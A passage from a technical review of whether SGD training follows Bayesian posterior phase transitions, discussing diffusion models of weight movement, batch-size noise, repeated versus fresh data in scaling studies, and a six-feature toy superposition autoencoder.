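Hennick and De Baerdemacker start with how far the weights travel from their starting point. In ordinary Brownian motion, this distance grows as √t. They found that networks move faster than this early in training and more slowly later. In a porous medium, narrow channels and dead ends cause such a slowdown by obstructing the particle.

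Two numbers describe the obstruction. One is the LLC, λ. The other is the spectral dimension, d_s, which measures how quickly the run explores the pores. The volume it has explored by time t grows as t^{d_s/2}. A relation from the physics of porous media, the Alexander–Orbach relation, then implies that distance grows as

t^{d_s/(2λ)}

For a language model with about a million parameters, trained on short children's stories, the estimates are 32 for λ and 21.4 for d_s. The distance the model travels grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 1/3, so it needs about eight times as many steps to travel twice as far.

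The next step is an equation for the probability distribution of the weights over many runs. It includes a memory of past movement, which produces the slowdown. At a steady state the memory term vanishes. If the diffusion coefficient D is also constant within a region, the solution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

where γ is a constant that sets the strength of the downhill pull. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and nβ = γ/D. The geometry enters through D = ξ^{2 − 2λ/d_s}, where ξ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the result as a posterior corrected for accessibility, with extra weight on regions that SGD can reach easily. Once again, training time does not appear in the formula.

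In their abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify the steady state with "if it exists". They prove in an appendix that it does not exist in an unbounded parameter space if the distance travelled contains even a small term proportional to t. Their derivation also requires λ to be roughly constant within the region, which they expect to hold away from phase transitions. The derivation therefore describes a network that has settled within a phase, and cannot be used to compare the phases on either side of a transition.

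Treating D as a single number is also questionable. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the full diffusion matrix to be proportional to the Hessian, and prove that it comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix as η/B goes to zero. This happens only because the whole matrix shrinks to zero, while the ratio between its strongest and weakest directions stays the same. Noise proportional to the Hessian gives the wrong distribution even for a quadratic loss.

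Their movement experiments covered image classifiers and language models. For three small language models, a power law fitted the distance travelled with an r² of about 0.98. However, they obtained d_s by multiplying the fitted slope by 2λ, so with any other value of λ, d_s would have changed to compensate and the fit would have been just as good. The fits therefore show that late movement follows a power law, but not that the LLC determines its exponent.

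The estimates of the spectral dimension d_s were also unstable. Fifty networks with the same architecture and settings were trained on handwritten digits, each starting from different initial weights. Their LLCs were between about 18 and 24, but their estimates of d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. With ξ = 0.5, the value from a different experiment in the same paper, D would be about 2 for one of these networks and about 500 million for another. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative values to fast early movement, which they did not remove from these runs.

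In another experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker directly compared the distribution of SGD solutions with the posterior. They trained 500 copies of a small network, from different initial weights, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They discarded the runs that did not converge, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and counted how many fell in each. To approximate the posterior they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the sampler that also estimates the LLC. One cluster held a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior samples. After the correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of 0.009.

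Two choices make this agreement less impressive. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted ξ by comparing the predicted and observed SGD distributions. The sign of the correction also depends on ξ, since D rises with λ/d_s when ξ is below 1 and falls when ξ is above 1. They also started the posterior sampler from SGD solutions with low loss and low LLC, so it could easily miss phases that the posterior might favour but SGD never reached. The comparison used only finished runs, so it doesn't test the order in which a run visits its phases.

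The model does contain one result about time. For a nearly flat region with equal noise in every direction, the time a run takes to leave is proportional to

ε^λ/(DC)

where ε is the permitted loss and C measures how easily a particle can find the exits. With ε = 0.01 and everything else equal, a region with λ = 1 holds a run a hundred times as long as a region with λ = 2. This could help to explain why networks linger in simple phases at constant temperature. But the posterior leaves a phase at a sample size that depends on the loss and LLC of the phase that replaces it. The escape time depends on the exits instead, so the two need not put transitions in the same order.

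The model does not describe sudden transitions. In experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises, small batches produced abrupt jumps in the weights and the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their equation would need an additional term to describe these jumps, but they do not analyse that term.

### Could noise influence the order of learning?

Zhang and colleagues derive a way that noise might affect which parts of a function a network learns first. They divide the network's prediction error into directions, each of which shrinks at its own rate, and ask which will shrink fastest as the network's features change. More parameter settings produce a small change to the function in some directions than in others. Noise makes the network wander among these settings, and according to the theory, this favours arrangements where the error shrinks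 fastest in the directions with the most settings. Under further statistical assumptions, these are the smooth directions in ReLU networks, so such networks would tend to learn the smooth parts of a function first.

The effect grows with the noise and disappears without it. Zhang and colleagues define the temperature in a setting where each training step uses a new example with a noisy label. The temperature is then proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the label noise. The theory requires this noise to be equally strong in every direction of function space, which is not the case for minibatches from a fixed dataset. They report no experiments, but propose comparing noisy and noiseless training at the same loss to test whether the preference weakens as predicted.

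Their discussion also outlines a possible answer to the constant-temperature argument. The number of parameter settings that realise a function near the current one depends on the network's current error. The free energies of two competing solutions could therefore cross as the error changes, even if T stays constant. A learning-rate schedule could also make them cross. Zhang and colleagues leave the competing solutions, the barriers between them and the dynamics of the transition to future work. Plateaus are also a problem for this explanation, because the error barely changes on a plateau and so would shift the balance only slightly.

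### Changing the noise during a run

If noise were needed to order the stages, or if temperature determined which stage a network had reached, changing the batch size should change what the network learns. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Implicit Bias* on two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model. They compared runs after the same number of gradient steps, so runs with larger batches used more examples.

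In single-pass training, the runs with less noise had a lower loss throughout. (For the ImageNet image dataset, Vyas and colleagues approximated single-pass training with ten epochs of randomly altered images.) The difference in loss could mean that noisy runs learn different, worse solutions, or that they follow the same path with random errors added. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size partway through training.

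In one experiment, GPT-2-small trained with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then with batches of 512 at the same learning rate. By the formula for nβ, this change cuts the temperature to an eighth. The loss dropped quickly, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted slightly later. When the batch size was instead reduced from 512 to 64, the loss rose at once and followed a shifted version of the curve from a run that used batches of 64 throughout. An image classifier showed the same pattern, except that the curves matched without a shift when the batch size increased.

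Lowering a temperature within one phase would produce this sudden drop. The average excess loss there is about λ/(nβ), so cutting the temperature to an eighth should cut the excess to an eighth. If the noise had instead kept GPT-2-small in an earlier phase, the model would have had to go through the missing stages after the switch. The speed of the drop suggests that the model had already learned most of what those stages contained, and that the noise had obscured this progress.

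Two networks can have equal losses and still compute different functions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions. They trained an image classifier with batches of 32 for 1,500 steps, then increased the batch size to 512. Once its loss matched that of a network trained with batches of 512 throughout, the two networks' predictions differed about as much as those of two networks trained with batches of 512 from different initial weights. The same was true of GPT-2-small. Networks that kept the smaller batch size made predictions that stayed further from those of the large-batch networks.

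Vyas and colleagues averaged over many predictions, which could hide a change in one rare ability, and they did not estimate LLCs or identify phases. Their least noisy runs still had batch noise, and they trained GPT-2-small with Adam, whose running averages complicate the link between batch size and temperature. They also note that in some artificial problems, noise lets a network escape a minimum that would otherwise trap it. Still, the large networks they trained on fresh data learned much the same functions despite large differences in noise.

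Noise had a lasting effect when the networks reused their data. On a fixed dataset of either 50,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet, or about 100 million tokens of text, runs with larger batches improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than runs with smaller batches.

A temperature could explain this difference. In the invented example, phase C fits the noise in a dataset of 1,000 examples and overtakes phase B when nβ reaches about 9,100. At a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32 give nβ = 6,400, so the network would settle in phase B. Batches of 64 give nβ = 12,800, so it would settle in phase C, which has higher complexity and predicts worse on new data. Gradient noise would then determine where the run ends, even though the temperature stayed constant and did not affect the order of the earlier stages.

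A direct test of whether cooling causes transitions would change the learning rate or batch size while the network is on a plateau. If cooling triggers the next transition, lowering the learning rate should bring it forward. If the network is slowly moving downhill, halving the rate should roughly double the number of steps that remain. Enlarging the batch would be a cleaner test because it cools the network without shortening its steps. A larger batch should bring the transition forward if cooling causes it. If descent along the gradient causes it, the timing should hardly change, or the transition might come later because noise had been helping the network leave the plateau.

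## Experiments comparing repeated data with fresh data

On a fixed dataset, training time can substitute for sample size only if a network learns about as much from a step on an old example as from a step on a new one. Several groups have tested this by training the same network on repeated data and on fresh data. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, batch size had a lasting effect only when the networks reused data.

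### The deep bootstrap

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared pairs of training runs with the same architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule. In the "Real World", a network goes over a fixed set of n examples repeatedly. In the "Ideal World", every batch is new. If f_t is the Real World network after t steps and g_t is the Ideal World network, then

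TestError(f_t) = TestError(g_t) + [TestError(f_t) − TestError(g_t)]

The first term measures how fast the network learns from unlimited data. The term in brackets, the bootstrap error, measures how much repeating data raises the test error. The usual decomposition splits the test error into the training error and the gap between training and test error. It is not very informative for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because the training error is zero and the gap is the whole test error.

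The name refers to the bootstrap, a technique that the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It estimates how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the existing data, with replacement, as if those data were the whole population. Nakkiran and colleagues treat a training run as a function whose input is a sequence of examples and whose output is the test error of the resulting network. In the Ideal World the sequence consists of new examples, and in the Real World an equally long sequence repeats the same n examples. The difference between the two test errors is the bootstrap's error from substituting a sample for the population. The correspondence is slightly loose because the experiments used each example once per epoch instead of drawing at random with replacement. Existing theory about the bootstrap does not cover neural networks.

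They measured "soft error", which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind are labeled "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" otherwise. With unlimited data, a network learns these probabilities, always guesses "cat", and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has memorized its training labels behaves more like one that guesses "cat" at random 80% of the time, so it is wrong 32% of the time. Both networks have a soft error of 32%. Using soft error therefore removes one difference between training on repeated data and training on fresh data in advance, although the gap in ordinary error was often fairly small too.

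Ideal World training needs a very large dataset, so Nakkiran and colleagues built CIFAR-5M from 6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, labeled by an accurate classifier. Their Real World networks trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, while their Ideal World networks made one pass through 5 million. With batches of 128, both runs took about 39,000 steps.

The Real World and Ideal World soft errors at the end of training were close for a range of standard networks, from fully connected ones to modern convolutional ones, and for initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two errors were often within 3% of each other. A second experiment used real photographs of hunting dogs and birds. Real World training used 10,000 of them for 120 epochs. Only 155,000 were available, so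 Ideal World training approximated fresh data by making nearly eight passes through randomly altered copies of all of them.

Changes in training also had similar effects in both worlds. When the learning rate dropped partway through a run, the error fell in both. A convolutional network generalised much better than a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions, and it also learned faster from fresh data.

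### Where the two worlds separate

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the two worlds only until the Real World network reached 1% training error. After that, its test performance hardly changed, whereas the Ideal World network kept improving. They then varied the size of the Real World dataset for one architecture, ResNet-18. Each run stayed roughly on the Ideal World curve until it had fitted its own training set. A larger dataset brought the run somewhat closer to the curve, but it mainly let the run follow the curve for longer.

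Randomly cropping and flipping the pictures also postponed the separation. Data augmentation similarly helped models that predict the forces on atoms in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). When these models were trained on 1% of the data for 100 epochs, loss no longer followed the power law that relates it to computation in single-pass training, but augmentation restored this relationship.

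Until a network has fitted its training set, an offline step, which reuses training examples, improves it about as much as an online step, which uses fresh ones. After t such steps with batch size B, the network is about as accurate as if it had seen tB different examples. Training time therefore tracks the online sample count, although the ordinary posterior on the 50,000 training images never changes.

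This is only half of what the hypothesis requires, because the experiment used SGD in both worlds and didn't compare it with a posterior. The hypothesis also requires single-pass SGD to match a posterior conditioned on the same examples. In single-index models with a high information exponent, that match fails by a factor that grows with the dimension. Two networks with equal soft errors could also be in different phases, since neither their predictions nor their LLCs have to agree.

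A further difficulty is that the free energy in singular learning theory uses the log loss, which differed drastically between the two worlds on test data even though the soft error matched. As a Real World network converges, its weights keep growing and its probabilities approach 0 and 1, even for pictures it gets wrong. The soft error of a confident mistake can't exceed 1, but its log loss has no upper limit.

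Even the soft error isn't guaranteed to match between the two worlds. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample in linear regression, using the squared error. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, of which ten have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.1, and the label is a linear function of the input. With 20 training examples, the error is far lower in the Ideal World than in the Real World. When the label is instead the sign of that function and there are 100 examples, the gap is small. Early stopping in linear regression provably resembles a tempered posterior mean, but that theorem compares two learners with the same examples, so it doesn't imply that repeating 20 examples gives the same result as training on new ones.

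*Similarity and Generalization* (Fonseca and Guidetti, 2022) repeats the comparison with networks that judge whether two images of handwritten digits belong to the same class. The networks trained on 12,000 pairs for 40 epochs in the Real World and on 480,000 pairs once in the Ideal World. How closely the two results matched depended on the architecture and the loss function. With 10% of the pair labels wrong, a fully connected network's Real World curve diverged from its Ideal World curve after fewer steps than that of a convolutional network of nearly the same size, which used a different loss.

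With noisy labels, the errors in the two worlds no longer matched in any setting Fonseca and Guidetti tried. The noise raised the error in both worlds, but more in the Real World, where the network trained on the same wrong labels in every epoch. Repetition also amplifies the sampling noise of a tempered posterior, by a factor of √β. However, Fonseca and Guidetti plotted ordinary test error, for which Nakkiran and colleagues expected a gap when a network memorizes noisy labels, so the choice of measure may explain part of the mismatch.

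### Effective data in language models

Language models are a harder test, because the next word is partly unpredictable and researchers score the models by their log loss. A run of k epochs over U unique tokens (words or parts of words) processes kU tokens. The practical question is how many fresh tokens would give the same loss in a single pass.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. For the same amount of computation, up to four epochs of repeated data gave almost the same loss as unique data. With more repetition, the value of extra computation eventually fell to zero. They summarized this with an effective amount of data,

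U × [1 + r(1 − e^{−(k−1)/r})]

where r is a constant fitted to the runs. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, the formula assumes that each further exposure to a token is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one, and the exponential approximates the sum of this series. The first few repeats count almost fully, and no number of epochs can make the dataset worth more than 1 + r times its size.

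This is an increasing function from training time to sample size, as the strong version of the hypothesis requires. As in the deep bootstrap, though, the sample size is how much fresh data the same optimizer would need. The constant has also not carried over well between experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports r = 7.8 for its own models and r = 23.8 for the 2023 runs, so repetition could be worth at most about 9 or about 25 times the dataset, depending on which value is used.

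Theory gives another reason to doubt that r is a constant. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses multi-epoch SGD in linear regression and finds that, while the number of epochs is small, k epochs are worth about k times the data. It also finds that larger datasets can be repeated more, and its experiments with language models support this result.

Lovelace and colleagues object mainly that in the 2023 formula, effective data can only increase with more epochs, whereas in practice the loss can start to rise. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their own formula counts repeated tokens as fully useful but adds an overfitting penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. On their multi-epoch runs, the 2023 formula explained 58% of the variance in loss, while theirs, with four fitted constants in the penalty,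 explained 99%.

Take a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that depends on the number of epochs k is

1.406 k^{−0.427} + 0.00518 (k − 1)^{1.675}

The first term is the loss due to limited data if every token were new, and the second is the penalty. At eight epochs they are 0.578 and 0.135, which sum to 0.713. A single pass over m times as much fresh data would give 1.406 m^{−0.427}, which equals 0.713 when m is about 4.9. Eight epochs on 200 million tokens are therefore equivalent to one pass over about 980 million fresh tokens.

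The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of epochs, and also for strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights more at every step. Each entry is the size of the equivalent fresh dataset as a multiple of the original dataset's size.

| Epochs | 2023 formula with r = 7.8 | Penalty, weight decay 0.1 | Penalty, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
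| 8 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the value peaks at about eight epochs, and sixteen epochs are worth less than four. An effective sample size read off the loss therefore rises and then falls, while the strong version needs it to keep rising. Each row describes a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the numbers don't trace a single run over time. With strong weight decay, the value peaks later, at about thirteen epochs, and has begun to fall by sixteen. How much data a given amount of training time can replace thus depends on weight decay, which a Bayesian would regard as closer to a choice of prior.

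The recommendations from such formulas also depend on how they are fitted. The 2023 analysis recommended spending extra computation on smaller models and more epochs, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs. They traced the disagreement to the baseline for single-pass training, which the 2023 analysis had taken from another group's runs. That baseline explained only 71% of the variance in the 2023 single-pass runs. Refitting it raised this to 99%, and the 2023 law then also favoured larger models.

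### The latest estimates

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured a single-pass loss curve for each model size and read the effective amount of data from it, to avoid depending on a fitted law. They defined the value of a repeated token as the number of extra fresh tokens that would give the same improvement, divided by the number of repeated tokens. Their main models had 23 to 361 million parameters, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors).

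Tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all the repeated tokens then fell with each further epoch, and it fell fastest when training used few tokens per parameter. It reached one half at about

2.7 × (total tokens / parameters)^{0.24}

epochs, where the total includes repeats. For a model with 185 million parameters and a billion unique tokens, this comes to about 6.3 epochs. The 5.3 billion repeated tokens would then do the work of about 2.65 billion fresh ones.

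Chai and Xiong had 80 multi-epoch runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same amount of unique data, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single pass. A formula that adds a non-negative amount of effective data for each repeat can't account for this.

The best number of epochs also depends on the model's size and the kind of text. In a separate set of runs with a billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for a model with 2 billion. For models with 59 million parameters, training for 16 epochs raised the loss well above its minimum on computer code but not on books.

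These results agree with those of Lovelace and colleagues for the second epoch but not for later ones. In the worked example, the model processes 6.4 tokens per parameter over eight epochs, and with standard weight decay a repeated token is worth about 0.56 fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong tested eight epochs at both 5 and 10 tokens per parameter and found that a repeated token was worth at most 0.1 fresh tokens. They used a different optimizer and no weight decay, which could explain much of the difference.

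The choice of formula is also open. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) generally found that an older law, apparently the one from 2023, fitted its results better than newer alternatives. It also criticizes Lovelace and colleagues for using the same training settings at every scale. The two papers' results may be compatible, because the 2023 formula fits the runs of Lovelace and colleagues much better under strong weight decay, where it explains 95% of the variance among multi-epoch runs. If careful tuning keeps the loss from rising, a formula that cannot represent a rise fits almost as well as one that can.

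In another experiment, Chai and Xiong changed only the order of the repeats. Some models went through the whole dataset once per epoch, while others trained on one portion several times in a row before moving on to the next. Both groups saw the same tokens the same number of times, but consecutive repetition raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. A tempered posterior with β = k doesn't depend on the order of the copies, so neither β nor an effective sample size based only on counts can represent the difference between the two groups.

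### When repetition beats fresh data

Chai and Xiong found no sign that repeated data can be better than new data on ordinary text. They trained models with 45 million parameters on web text, code and books, replacing part of the fresh data with a smaller subset repeated about 2 to 32 times. All nine mixtures they tried on each kind of text did worse than fresh data alone.

Repeated data can work better than fresh data on mathematical tasks. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to find greatest common divisors, multiply in modular arithmetic and compute matrix eigenvalues. After the same number of training steps, models that had reused a small set of examples outperformed models that had seen a larger set once. Models also learned faster and performed better when they saw a small random subset of examples often and the rest were sampled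 normally.

The better models had seen fewer distinct examples, so more information cannot explain their advantage. A Bayesian learner with an accurate prior never gains, on average, by replacing new examples with copies of old ones. The advantage must therefore come from how SGD searches for a solution. The theorems on batch reuse suggest one mechanism, in which a second step on the same example detects patterns that the first step misses, but these theorems apply to simpler networks with Gaussian inputs.

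Long plateaus may be part of the explanation. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), whose subtitle mentions benefits of repetition, studies tasks in which a transformer improves suddenly once it has learned which few parts of its input matter. Longer inputs and larger vocabularies delay this improvement. If repetition shortens the plateau before it, repetition could help most on tasks where the score depends on one thing the model learns late in training, and have little effect on a language model's average loss.

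The results on the mathematical tasks are harder to reconcile with the strong version than overfitting is. Overfitting limits how long training can replace data. In the mathematical tasks, a network trained on fewer distinct examples is further along than one trained on more for the same number of steps. If the posterior on each network's own examples determined its stage, the network with more distinct examples should on average be further along.

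## A small autoencoder in which both the posterior and SGD were measured

Testing whether SGD follows the posterior requires measuring both on the same model. The comparisons between repeated and fresh data measured only SGD, but Chen and colleagues measured both in their small autoencoder. It has few enough parameters for a sampler to explore the posterior, and its solutions are simple enough to recognise by their shape.

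### A network whose solutions are polygons

The autoencoder is a version of the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Each input is a list of six features. One of them, picked at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

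output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W contains two numbers for one feature and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The vector b contains a bias for each of the six outputs, so the network has 18 parameters. When feature i has the value μ, output j is μ(W_i·W_j) + b_j, or zero if that sum is negative. Six arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so some features interfere.

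One solution, the 4-gon, gives four features arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a square. It reproduces those four perfectly and always outputs zero for the other two. Each of those two adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is active one time in six and its squared value averages 1/3 when it is active.

The 5-gon represents five features with arrows of length 1.17 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each with a bias of −0.28, and still ignores the sixth feature. If one of these five has the value 1, its own output is 1.09, the outputs of its two neighbours are 0.14 and the rest are zero. The 6-gon represents all six features, with arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62, but a neighbour's output can reach 0.25.

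Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss and proved that these polygons are critical points. They listed 18 families of critical points for six features, but did not claim that the list is complete. Some are 4-gons in which one or more corners are dead, meaning that a large negative bias keeps the output at zero. In others, the network always outputs 1/12 for a feature it does not represent. Since 1/12 is that feature's average value, this lowers the loss by 1/144 compared with outputting zero. A 5-gon that gives this constant output for the sixth feature is called a 5⁺-gon.

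For the polygons with the lowest losses, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the loss can rise in at most 17 of the 18 directions. At the 6-gon, it rises in all 17. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can vary within limits without affecting any output, so the loss stays constant in three more directions. At the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must be 1/12, so the loss rises in all 17.

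| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

### The posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon

To measure the posterior, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each sample size and gave the parameters a standard Gaussian prior. For each dataset they ran six Markov chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 parameter settings in total. They assigned each setting to a phase by drawing the smallest polygon that encloses all six arrows, then counting its corners and the positive biases.

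The posterior shifted from the 5-gon phase to the 6-gon phase between n = 600 and n = 700. Counting corners could put a parameter in the wrong phase, so similar posterior samples were also grouped into clusters, and examples from each cluster were inspected. Above n = 400, the posterior samples were close to known critical points. At smaller n, the posterior was more spread out, and many samples did not resemble any particular polygon.

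When the measurement was repeated with only five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grew, as the free energy formula predicts. The formula also correctly predicts that the 4⁺-gon never holds the most posterior mass, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. A formula that always predicted a move to the next lower loss would have been wrong about the 4⁺-gon. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated the posterior at every sample size.

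The method is unreliable at large sample sizes. At n = 4,000, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, so the measured proportions depended on where the chains started. A sampler can therefore also get stuck in a phase that holds little of the posterior mass. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this problem at the sample sizes they used to locate the transition.

### Why the formula predicts about 600

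The 6-gon's loss is lower than the 5-gon's by 0.02055 and its LLC is higher by 1.5. Their free energies are therefore equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + Δc

If the two phases have equal constants, this gives n ≈ 445, well below the range in which the transition occurred. Chen and colleagues get 601 by estimating Δc from the prior. A standard Gaussian prior penalises a parameter setting by half its squared length. This penalty is 3.62 for the 5-gon and 6.38 for the 6-gon, which has longer arrows and larger biases. The difference of 2.75 delays the transition by about 156 samples.

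The agreement between 601 and the observed range is less exact than it looks, because the calculation includes only the prior's part of the constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood and assume that the prior contributes most. But in each direction where the loss rises quadratically with curvature h, the integral over the phase gains a factor of √(2π/(nh)). The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon. The 2π in these factors lowers Δc by 1.5 log 2π, or 2.76, which cancels the prior's entire contribution. The calculation also omits the curvatures' effect on Δc.

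The loss is also inconsistent by a factor of two. Chen and colleagues write that their sampler used a likelihood proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), but the table lists the full squared error. Halving the loss and keeping Δc at 2.75 gives a predicted critical sample size of about 1,320.

The samples at n = 1,000 suggest that the sampler used the halved loss. With the full loss and the same constants, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the mass of the 5-gon and about 50,000 times the mass of the 5⁺-gon. A run that keeps 3,000 samples should then contain about two 5-gons and no 5⁺-gons. But the run that Chen and colleagues inspected contained a distinct cluster of 5-gons and a few 5⁺-gons. Halving the loss makes the posterior shift more gradually, so both can appear in the sample, though slow movement of the chains between phases could also have contributed.

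If so, the omitted constants must have brought the transition back down from 1,320 samples to between 600 and 700. Either way, the transition exists, goes in the predicted direction, and happens at hundreds of samples rather than tens or tens of thousands. The data do not support a more precise claim about the formula's accuracy.

### What SGD did on 1,000 examples

Chen and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 examples in every epoch, with a learning rate of 0.005. In the first set of experiments, each run started from a 4-gon with a little Gaussian noise added to its parameters. They chose this starting point so that runs would pass through several high-loss critical points early on, but most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition. Seven runs with transitions appear in an appendix and another in the main text.

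In the featured run, the network first reproduces three features, then learns a fourth and a fifth. The loss drops from about 0.153 to 0.104 and then to 0.069, with a plateau at each level. The estimated LLC rises in steps as the loss falls, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the other runs with transitions, every drop in loss also comes with a jump in the estimated LLC.

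The second set had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs each, which started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus, at losses that match the catalogued critical points. Plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

The matching losses are good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, in which the same critical points organise both processes. Chen and colleagues calculated the critical points' losses from an exact formula, so the plateaus could easily have appeared at other values. They sampled the posterior with a different algorithm, and the samples clustered around polygons from the same catalogue.

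The rising staircase is weaker evidence, partly because both sets of runs started from simple solutions. The 4-gons have low LLCs compared with the 5-gon and 6-gon, and the posterior at n = 100 also favours simple solutions. The experiment shows what SGD does from these starting points, but not whether it would reach such simple solutions from an ordinary random start.

The LLC estimates are also unreliable on the high-loss plateaus, where the sampling chain sometimes dropped to a phase with a lower loss. This explains the negative estimates at the standard settings. For a separate table of critical points, Chen and colleagues reduced the sampler's step size and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of samples had a lower loss than the critical point. The resulting estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon (exact value 8.5) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (exact value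 8.5).

### Do the training transitions have Bayesian antecedents?

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires a critical sample size for each pair of phases that training moves between. At that sample size, a third phase can hold more posterior mass than either of them.

Chen and colleagues list eight different transitions in their training runs. The next table describes what the network does with the six features before and after each transition. The critical sample sizes come from solving the free energy equation with the full loss, the constants from the prior, and the exact LLC where known or its estimate otherwise.

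| Features reproduced | Features set to average | Features set to zero | Loss | LLC | Critical n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 → 0 | 2 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 220 |
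| 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 240 |
| 5 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,590 |

Every transition lowers the loss and raises the LLC, so each has a critical sample size according to the formula. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for six of the eight by plotting the free energies of the phases. They call the evidence inconclusive for the other two, in which the network goes from reproducing one feature to reproducing two. There the LLC rises by only 0.1 to 0.2, while the estimates have standard deviations between about 0.8 and 1. The predicted critical sample sizes are also so small that the formula, which holds for large n, may not describe the posterior.

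Even the larger critical sample sizes are rough. For the step from four features to five, Chen and colleagues give about 380 instead of 240, because they take the rise in the LLC to be 2. Correcting for the halved loss would roughly double most of the numbers in the table.

The hypothesis allows the posterior to make transitions that SGD never makes. In this experiment, for example, the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so. They suggest that the transition may be possible for SGD but very unlikely at any one step. Also, when an output stays at zero for every input, its bias receives no gradient, which would make the sixth feature hard to recover.

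### More passes did not act like more data

The table can also be used to check the strong version of the hypothesis, which requires an increasing effective sample size n(t), because some runs went through more than one transition. One run went from reproducing one feature to two and then three, with critical sample sizes of 23 and 94. Another went from two to three and then four, with 82 and 220. The featured run went from three to four and then five, with 190 and 240. The critical sample size rises in each run, as an increasing n(t) requires, although the gap between 190 and 240 is well within the error of the LLC estimates.

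Chen and colleagues instead check the order by testing whether the path gets flatter on a plot of loss against LLC. The observed paths do, although in the featured run the second step is only barely flatter than the first. A network that started by outputting zero for every feature, then learned one feature and then another while its remaining outputs stayed at zero, would fail this test. With the estimated LLCs, its second step would be steeper than its first, and the critical sample sizes would fall from about 90 to about 57.

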